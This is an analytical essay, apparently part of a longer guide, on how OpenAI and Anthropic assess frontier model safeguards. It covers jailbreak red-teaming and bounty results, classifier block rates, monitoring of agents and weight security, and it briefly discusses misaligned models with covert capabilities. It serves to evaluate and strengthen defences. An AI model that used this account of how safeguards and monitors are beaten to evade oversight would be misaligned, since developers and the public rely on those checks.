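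If a monitor only warns a human supervisor, it can fail to prevent harm even when it catches every problem, because a tired supervisor may approve everything it flags. For such monitors, OpenAI wants studies showing that people with the relevant expertise understand the warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 50% for its evidence that these protections would be enough. It praised the company for listing tests at all, but criticised the tests for being only "potential", lacking detail and covering only High capability. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI calls its lists illustrative and warns that many of the techniques still need research. A safeguards report for a real model should give the tests that were run, their results and the pass marks, rather than tests the company "could consider".

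### Security of the weights

A thief can run a stolen model beyond the developer's control, so Anthropic paired the deployment standard with an ASL-3 Security Standard, which required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and untargeted state operations. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

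Anthropic's reason was that further capability tests should show that the model would not make these groups much more dangerous. This links the security claim to the capability report, but a state with no use for help aimed at novices could still leak the model or pass it on to people who would use that help. Anthropic considered that a thief might make the model widely available, but judged this unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and the company would probably notice and act.

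Anthropic also widened the standard's exclusion of insiders on 14 May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. The exclusion had explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change added anyone with standing access to the systems that process the weights, or the right to request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal a model, but Anthropic called the revision minor.

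Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the weights are so large. If a model took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it out, and the security team would have that long to notice.

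The published account gives no figure for the limit, and Anthropic described the control as preliminary. Much of the other evidence concerns the company's effort rather than its results. For example, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range Anthropic had expected to need. The company also cited certifications and outside audits, and said an earlier audit had led to important suggestions for improving the design. More useful evidence would include how far hired attackers got, how long the security team took to spot them, and how many exceptions to the controls were still in force. Some of this has to stay secret, but the executives who decide whether to release a model should see it.

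OpenAI's list of security controls is mostly practices as well. Unlike its tables for misuse and misalignment, it has no column for efficacy.

### The UK's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published a general method for the misuse part of the work. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the method, and the full paper is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. There are five steps:

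1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards. System safeguards stop someone with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outside parties should either collect some of it or assess what the developer has collected.
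4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can undo an earlier result.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so.

The first step, stating what the safeguards must do, does the most to make the later steps rigorous. A company's usage policy might forbid customers to carry out cyberattacks. AISI would have the developer turn this rule for customers into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. Testers can check whether the safeguards meet that requirement and can demonstrate any failure.

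AISI supplies a template that turns the principles into concrete questions for the developer to answer. It wants developers to present their results in a similar form to their own executives and to outside evaluators, and it recommends publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary. The method does not cover theft of the weights or a misaligned model, so a developer that completes the template still has to write those two parts of the safeguards report.

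The method also does not produce a level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that red-teaming results are hard to connect to real decisions, so it builds on the five steps with an example argument that leads from those results to a stated level of risk, which depends on both capability and safeguards.

### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it published a redacted version of its internal report, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report covers nearly the same topics as AISI's five steps.

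Anthropic began by interpreting the word "robust" in its own standard. It said that nobody could put a well-grounded number on the risk of catastrophic harm, so it took the word to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that others might read the standard as requiring protection against every route, or perfect protection against some, but rejected those readings as disproportionate. Readers should therefore judge the evidence against the fairly modest claim that dangerous help had become much harder to get.

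The threat model assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the main danger was a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field, especially one that doesn't make the answers worse. Anthropic's central protection was a set of classifiers, AI models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous material, though Anthropic could exempt vetted customers from the blocking. It backed these up with slower monitors, firms hired to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bounty of up to $26,000 for anyone who reported a universal one. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester might need 50 hours to find one, which put the top reward at $520 an hour.

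The largest body of evidence came from a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and each needed at least an estimated 33. In an older test, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early system without finding a universal jailbreak that kept most of the detail in the answers.

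These results have serious caveats, most of which Anthropic stated itself. The classifiers it deployed were smaller and were designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been easier to beat. The public challenge used questions about chemical weapons, while the classifiers that protected Opus 4 at launch covered only biological ones. Anthropic had also found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. The 50-hour figure is therefore good evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence about the product customers used.

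Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks made the answers worse. It scored answers by how many important details they contained and wrote that an unguarded model did "consistently" much better than the jailbroken one. Across all eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 69% as much as the unguarded ones, though on one question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic noted that the testers moved on as soon as they reached a passing score. They might have scored higher overall if they had continued.

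A trial tested this loss of quality more directly. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with internet search, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. The trial is the most relevant evidence in the report because it measures help to a novice. But groups of eight can reveal only large differences, and Anthropic warned that the result might not hold for other jailbreaks.

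Anthropic tested its release-candidate classifiers with automated attacks. The classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This comparison partly addresses the worry that the newer classifiers were weaker, at least against known attacks. The newer classifiers also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that Anthropic made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions.

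The 99.7% block rate does not by itself rule out a universal jailbreak. If the set contained 400 variations of each of the 25 questions, a single technique that beat the classifiers on every question would account for only 25 of the 10,000 prompts, or 0.25%, and the overall block rate could still be 99.7%. Anthropic may have checked for this. A better report would give the success rate of the best single technique across all the questions.

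To show that it could repair failures, Anthropic trained classifiers on AI-generated variations of the first half of a set of old attacks and tested them on the second half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The company warned that some future attacks would get around such repairs and need new defences that could take months to develop.

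From this, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over an eight-week project, that is roughly six to eleven days, long enough for an attacker who saved up questions to get many answers. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the novice needs continual advice, since every failed experiment raises new questions, and weaker if the model can give a good plan in one sitting. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely the second case was. It still judged the protections sufficient, partly because it expected jailbreaks to degrade the answers and believed it could respond quickly.

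The evidence supports Anthropic's modest reading of its standard. Universal jailbreaks had previously been easy to find online, whereas making one now took a skilled person days of work. The plan for the period after release is less convincing. The criteria called for specifying in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range. Anthropic listed many things it would watch, and promised an investigation and corrective action within 30 days of learning about a material change. But the closest it came to giving a number that later events could prove wrong was its estimate of one day in five to ten. It described its possible responses as examples rather than commitments. Outsiders could not check two of the seven criteria, because Anthropic kept the details of its threat models and of partners' systems internal.

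### ChatGPT agent and later reports

OpenAI reached a similar point in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology. The system card describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether that content is dangerous enough to block.

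A reader of such a card needs the result for the whole monitor as well as for each stage. If the first stage finds 90% of the dangerous conversations and passes them to the second, which blocks 90% of those it receives, the monitor stops 81% overall.

Both companies' 2025 reports are now out of date, and Anthropic's approach has changed more. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not make confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophe, but it says its newer Risk Reports "quantify risk". Its sabotage reports also cover a danger that the 2025 safeguards report did not. Covering every model in one Risk Report gives a better picture of the company's total risk, but readers then have to check which safeguards protect which model.

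### Where safeguards reports go wrong

The most common weakness in a safeguards report is a long list of measures with little evidence that any of them works. Such a list is easy to write, and a longer one sounds safer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies. Until there is one, a reviewer can at least cross out every measure reported without a result and check whether the rest still cover every route to harm.

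Staff may also test each layer alone and assume that the layers fail independently. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are unrelated, but 10% do when the same attacks get past each filter. Failures may be correlated when a developer trains two classifiers on similar data, as Anthropic did with its input and output classifiers. Red-teamers should therefore attack the complete system as well as its parts, with the monitors running and staff responding as they normally would.

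Testers should also attack the same system that customers will use. Anthropic says it ran its bounty before the launch of Opus 4 with the new classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and moved it to Opus 4 afterwards. The classifiers may block equally well on both models, but any answers they miss are likely to be more useful to an attacker if they come from the stronger model. A model's protections can also differ between a chat app, a version for programmers and a partner's cloud service. GovAI recommends that developers report on each major configuration separately, because attackers will look for the weakest one.

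Finally, a block rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A classifier that blocked every question about biology would stop all biological misuse, but biologists couldn't use the model for their work. In Anthropic's test of rapid repairs, false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which Anthropic thought it could fix by adding more harmless examples to the training data. Customers will not put up with frequent false alarms for long, so the developer then has to loosen the classifier, which may make it easier to beat, or exempt more customers, which gives attackers more accounts to steal. Staff should therefore report the false-alarm rate and the block rate at the same settings, and measure both again whenever they change those settings.

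## Connecting the two reports: from capability to remaining risk

A developer can have an accurate capability report and an accurate safeguards report and still lack good grounds for releasing a model. Suppose testers find that a model can look at photographs of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. Other staff show that the model's filters reliably block typed requests for that kind of help. Both findings are true, but nobody has checked whether the filters also block requests that include photographs. To catch such gaps, someone has to trace each dangerous capability through the safeguards against it to the risk that remains.

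### Following one danger through both reports

OpenAI's framework covers most of this path. For each capability threshold, OpenAI names the risk that could follow and the kinds of safeguards it expects. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI expects security around the weights, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model. For High in AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls. Staff work out the details for each deployment, including the pass mark for each safeguard.

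The table follows one pathway for an invented model, with invented figures.

| Link | Entry for this pathway | What a reviewer sees if the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | Without safeguards, the model helps novices complete six of ten stand-in laboratory tasks; with a search engine alone they complete two | Safeguards with no stated danger, so nobody can tell how strong they need to be |
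| Threat pathway | A novice uses a jailbreak to ask about 60 questions over three months of failed experiments | Attack tests with no link to a harm, and no way to tell how fast a response must be |
| Safeguard requirement | A skilled attacker must need at least 200 hours to get usable answers to all 60 questions; staff must close any public jailbreak within three days | Results without a pass mark, so that almost any figure can look like success |
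| Safeguards | Classifiers that block answers; monitors that flag accounts; staff who search the web for jailbreaks | A goal with no means of reaching it |
| Evidence | Ten red-teamers spent 300 hours each, and one succeeded, after 260 hours; in five drills, staff closed a planted jailbreak within two days | A list of measures that may or may not work |
| Residual risk | A novice could buy an unpublished jailbreak, or save up questions and ask them before staff close a public one | An impression that the safeguards stop everyone |
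| Conditions of release | Chat app only; no fine-tuning (further training by customers); new tests if a jailbreak stays public for more than three days | A finding that sales staff can stretch to products nobody tested |

A polished report will seldom have an empty row, so a reviewer should also check that neighbouring rows match.

In the invented evidence, the safeguards passed because the only red-teamer who succeeded took longer than the required 200 hours. But if a hundred people of similar skill tried, one might well succeed in under 200 hours and sell the method. The developer should mention this under residual risk.

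When staff call a residual risk low, they may also mean either the total risk or only the risk that the new model adds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, as well as the model's ability and its safeguards. A new model may add little to what attackers can get elsewhere, even when the total risk is high. Executives need to know which risk the staff have judged.

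The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. For the invented model, it might ask for a larger red-team exercise or suggest releasing the model first to vetted customers.

### Why OpenAI stopped repeating the capability tests

OpenAI used to re-run the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, which skipped most of these links. It called this practice flawed in its 2025 change log but gave little explanation. The problems are easy to see in an example.

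Suppose a model scores 70% on a virology test without safeguards and 5% with them, because it refuses nearly every question. If a novice can raise the score to 68% by pasting in a jailbreak from the internet, the safeguards reduce the danger far less than the 5% score suggests.

Repeat tests also do not measure safeguards that work outside the model's answers. Staff who read flagged conversations and ban abusive accounts might stop a novice within a week, but neither their work nor an identity check changes the model's exam score. If a company gives the unrestricted model only to vetted virologists, the model will still score 70%, even if none of those customers would ever misuse it. OpenAI notes in the same change log that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

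A repeat test is still useful if the developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from the model itself, because the test measures that knowledge.

### Safety cases

A completed table lists an answer to each danger, but someone still has to argue that together the answers make the risk acceptable. Developers can make that argument in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment.

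The writers begin with a top claim, for example that a particular model, offered through a particular app, increases the risk from biological weapons by less than a stated amount. They divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and they state their assumptions. A critic can then challenge one claim and see how much of the argument depends on it. Since the top claim applies to a specific use and environment, the writers have to revisit the case when either changes.

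A developer that argues its model lacks the dangerous ability is making an inability case, and a capability report with a negative finding is close to one. If the model has the ability, the developer needs a control case, which relies on the measures that prevent misuse. A control case draws on both reports, because staff need the capability findings to work out how much protection is enough.

### From red-team hours to a level of risk

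*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is a control case for an imaginary developer. The developer's capability tests show that its AI assistant, without safeguards, would give novices real help with some large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant with safeguards adds less than a threshold, T, to the harm expected each year. To set T, it first has to turn a phrase such as "low risk" into a number, which OpenAI and Anthropic both avoided doing in their 2025 policies.

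Experts then write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the answers from the guarded assistant, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours.

Account bans need separate treatment, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. It bases the penalty on how long a second red team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

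The next step is to convert the hours into a lower chance of success. Suppose a novice would make Q requests a day with an unguarded assistant, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given time. The safeguards reduce risk because some novices give up before putting in the extra time.

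To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time that novices are willing to invest. It then multiplies the average by a, the number of attempts per year, and D, the expected damage from a success:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The function f(t) describes how many novices invest each length of time. The assistant's contribution is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded one, which appears to be a misprint.)

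In this invented example, a novice spends two months getting past the safeguards for every month of useful work. The novice therefore needs three months with the guarded assistant to get as far as one month with the unguarded one.

| Time the novice will invest | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
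| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 0.5% | 8% | 2.5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.13% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

The unguarded assistant adds 3.17 percentage points to the average chance of success, and the guarded one adds 0.67. At ten attempts a year, this means about one extra successful attack every three years without safeguards and one every 15 years with them. The developer multiplies the expected number of extra successful attacks per year by the damage per attack and compares the result with T.

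### Where the argument could fail

The red-team curves are the best-measured part of this calculation. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long novices persist, and nobody can check those estimates by testing the assistant. If novices made 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the added risk would double. If 40% of them persisted for six months and only 30% stopped after one month, the added risk would rise by about 60%.

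The comparison between the guarded and unguarded assistants is more reliable. In the invented example, the guarded assistant adds about 21% as much risk as the unguarded one, whatever the number of attempts or the damage, and 24% with the more patient novices. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that its safeguards remove most of the added risk and still have little idea whether the remainder is below T. Because the top claim is about T, it depends on the less reliable numbers.

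The calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* depends on six stated assumptions. The paper acknowledges that some are false but argues that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If a capable assistant led more people to try, the developer would underestimate the risk. Another is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. A real novice could skip the questions that are hardest to get answered. The example partly allows for this by letting red-teamers make the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest.

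Two other claims in the safety case deserve more suspicion than the formula. The first is that the assistant can add serious risk only through the one pathway the developer studied. The evidence for this is expert judgement of the capability tests, and red-teaming the known pathway won't reveal one the experts missed. The second is that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. A thief who copied the weights could remove them, so a real safety case would need the security evidence to support this claim.

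The developer also has to keep the risk below T after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. It continues red-teaming and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices who have just gained full access still need time to use it.

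The simulation assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which is doubtful if it gets much publicity. The one-month limit is also arbitrary, and far too long for a harm that someone could cause in days. The paper leaves fast-moving threats as an open problem. Its method suits long biological projects much better than cyberattacks, which might take an attacker with a working jailbreak only a few hours.

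For these reasons, the paper calls its formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. I'd be wary of any report that quotes the final figure without showing how it changes under other reasonable estimates.

### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on only one safeguard. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes protections at every stage from research to public release. Combining the evidence for several safeguards into one figure is difficult.

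Suppose an attacker's request has to get past three layers of safeguards. Tested separately, the first misses 10% of attacks, the second 20% and the third 30%. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 6 in every 1,000.

Now suppose attacks that get past the first layer also tend to get past the others. The second layer misses 80% of the attacks that get past the first, and the third misses 90% of those that get past the first two.

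| | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Past the first layer | 100 | 100 |
| Past the second layer | 20 | 80 |
| Past the third layer | 6 | 72 |

Twelve times as many attacks get through, yet testers who tried each layer alone on all 1,000 attacks could measure the same miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in both cases. The second layer could miss 80 of the 100 attacks that got past the first and 120 of the other 900, still 200 in total. From the three separate rates, a reviewer can conclude only that between 0 and 100 attacks get past all three layers.

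Testing the complete system would settle the question, but showing with 95% confidence that no more than 0.6% of attacks get through would take about 500 independent attempts without a success. A report that multiplies each layer's separate rate instead should explain why the layers are expected to fail on different attacks, as a text classifier and an identity check might.

### When a report expires

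Even a complete and well-argued case applies only to the model and conditions that staff tested. OpenAI recognises that a significant change can make either report "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. Each change affects the two reports differently.

| Change | Capability report | Safeguards report |
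|---|---|---|
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Staff need to test what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it | Results for trained refusals may no longer hold; monitors on the developer's servers still can |
| The developer releases the weights | Attackers can retrain the model and add any tools they like | The developer's filters, monitors and bans no longer protect it, and the developer cannot recall the copies |
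| The model gets new tools, such as a web browser | It may be able to carry out steps that it could previously only describe | Monitors built for conversations may miss harmful actions |
| The developer trains a stronger successor | A finding of "not reached" lapses; a finding of "reached" will usually still hold | Evidence for the filters may carry over, but any answer that slips through is more useful to an attacker |
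| Months pass without a change | People find better ways to draw out the model's ability | Attackers find new jailbreaks |

A stronger successor can also cross a higher threshold, which makes the old safeguards insufficient even if they work as well as before. For example, OpenAI says Astra's Critical rating required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few new safeguards, and little new testing of them, beyond what earlier deployments already have. This is sensible, because repeating months of red-teaming for a minor update would waste time that testers could spend on new attacks. Models that OpenAI compresses or adapts from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe they have become significantly more capable.

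However, reusing a Safeguards Report may leave a new deployment with less scrutiny than it needs. OpenAI's framework covers a deployment if it might plausibly reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". Someone therefore has to judge whether the existing report adequately addresses the new deployment's risks before the full review begins, and that person may be too generous. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, but someone must first recognise that a case is ambiguous.

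A reviewer can often spot an outdated report by checking whether the model version, tools and customer access it describes match what the company now sells. The date of the last red-team exercise matters more than the date on the cover, because staff can update the text without repeating the tests. The reviewer should also check whether the developer has changed the threshold since the report was written, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in May 2026.

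Better attack methods can also make the evidence out of date. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat the bounty hunters' combined findings, and Anthropic declared the goal met in October. If attackers can build similar systems, the number of hours a human needs to find a jailbreak will soon be a poor measure of the effort an attack actually takes.

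### Anthropic's combined Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has written Risk Reports instead of separate Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a chapter on Risk Reports but none on the other two. Anthropic did not explicitly announce the end of the pair in the policy's introduction or in its post on version 3.0, though in that post it called its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 a "proto-Risk Report" and said that writing it had been useful. Anthropic still reports what each new model can do in the model's system card, as it did for Opus 5.5.

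In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how the models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards relate to one another, and assess the overall risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks, and describe any gap between its own protections and those it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes the report with some redactions, and in some circumstances the policy requires an outside review.

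The August 2026 report combines the two kinds of evidence. In the section on misaligned models, Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, would have belonged in a capability report. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned, and two concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. If severe misalignment were pervasive and unnoticed, Anthropic claims only that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It relies more on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. A reader with only a list of safeguards could miss how much the argument depends on that claim.

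Anthropic gave three main reasons for rewriting its policy:

- Capability thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
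- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and were giving more weight to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic pointed to a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

The first reason supports a combined report. When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it makes sense to describe the danger and the protections together and estimate the remaining risk. The other two are reasons for Anthropic to promise less on its own, which it could have done while keeping two reports.

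The August report gives a better picture of the company's total risk and also covers some models that Anthropic has not released. A full public report also gives outsiders much more of the reasoning than a summary of an internal document would.

But a Risk Report is not tied as closely to a particular release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and new models come out in between. Opus 5.5 appeared in September, and the next full report could be as late as February 2027. Anthropic can issue updates on individual models in the meantime, and version 3.3 of its policy refined how it does so. Reviews come out later still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July but came out on 5 November, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from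 the models it assessed was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The larger loss is the fixed standard for judging safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the company's original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and staff had a written standard for judging those safeguards. Under the newer policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. For more dangerous capabilities, it separates its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends to the industry, and says it cannot commit to those measures unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat the goals in its new safety roadmap as hard commitments either.

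The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, though he credits the company for admitting the change in advance. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but relying on this argument makes a Risk Report harder to reject. A reviewer could fault a Safeguards Report for falling short of the written standard, but to reject a Risk Report, the reviewer may have to dispute Anthropic's view of what its competitors will do and how much good its models bring.

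## Deciding whether to release: company procedures and the case of GPT-6 Astra

After staff have written the reports, someone at the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at Critical, the higher of the two capability levels in its Preparedness Framework. Four weeks before the release, when staff first suspected that Astra was Critical, the framework had no worked-out safeguards for that level.

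### How OpenAI decides

The chief executive or a designee normally decides after the Safety Advisory Group has read both reports and recommended release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. If red-teamers had beaten the safeguards only when the model could browse the web, for instance, the group might recommend launching without browsing instead of delaying. This approach works well for a fault with clear boundaries, but it puts some pressure on members to find a way to launch.

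The group has little independence from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI also lets leadership decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This stops a slow or divided group from delaying an urgent decision, but a chief executive could also use it to release a model before the group has given its advice. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and so could learn of a disagreement, but the public might not, because OpenAI does not promise to publish the recommendation.

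The Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company's safety decisions. The board can reverse a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review (quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, 2026). His account suggests that the committee reviews models before launch, although the framework only permits this. Reviewing a model early is much more useful than reversing its release, because by then attackers may already have used it.

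### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protections. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it can then lower its requirements only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
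- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival's model without safeguards leads to two extra successful attacks a year. If OpenAI released an equally capable model without safeguards, and the same attackers chose between them, the total would still be about two. But if OpenAI's model were easier to use, or better at one difficult step, some attackers who failed with the rival's model would succeed with OpenAI's, and the total might rise to three. To show that its release had not increased the overall risk, OpenAI would have to test the rival's model about as carefully as it tests its own.

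OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents it from having the worst safeguards, but still allows it to weaken them a lot. If an attacker needs two hours to beat the rival's safeguards and 50 hours to beat OpenAI's, OpenAI could weaken its own until they take only three hours to beat and still keep the promise. The main obstacle to doing so would be the overall-risk condition, which OpenAI assesses itself.

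Rivals' models can also affect a decision without public notice. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI has to announce a change only when it formally adjusts its requirements. An outsider would therefore have trouble telling whether a model was approved because it is well guarded or because it adds little to the risk that other models already pose. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its public explanations of the Astra release.

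### How Anthropic's decision differs

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive needed the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement to release a model, at least on paper. Under its current policy, Anthropic still makes the decision itself, but it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report.

The larger difference is that OpenAI's leaders need safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, while Anthropic has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. Under Anthropic's standard, a model with a moderate remaining risk and large benefits could pass. OpenAI's wording is loose enough that its leaders might also approve such a model, but they would have to argue that the risk was small.

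In August 2026, OpenAI was pausing some of its training, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. This difference is weak evidence about which company's procedure is stricter, since they were judging different models after different incidents.

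### Astra's four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI deployed its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same rating. On 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

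OpenAI began moving Astra to isolated test environments with less network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Work that did not yet meet the new requirements had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and that the delay may be the first case of a frontier developer committing to slow work on its own model over cyber concerns.

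OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs and some Astra training and evaluation continued, but many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI also described the new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably broken a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, so OpenAI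 has a financial reason to limit it to dangerous models.

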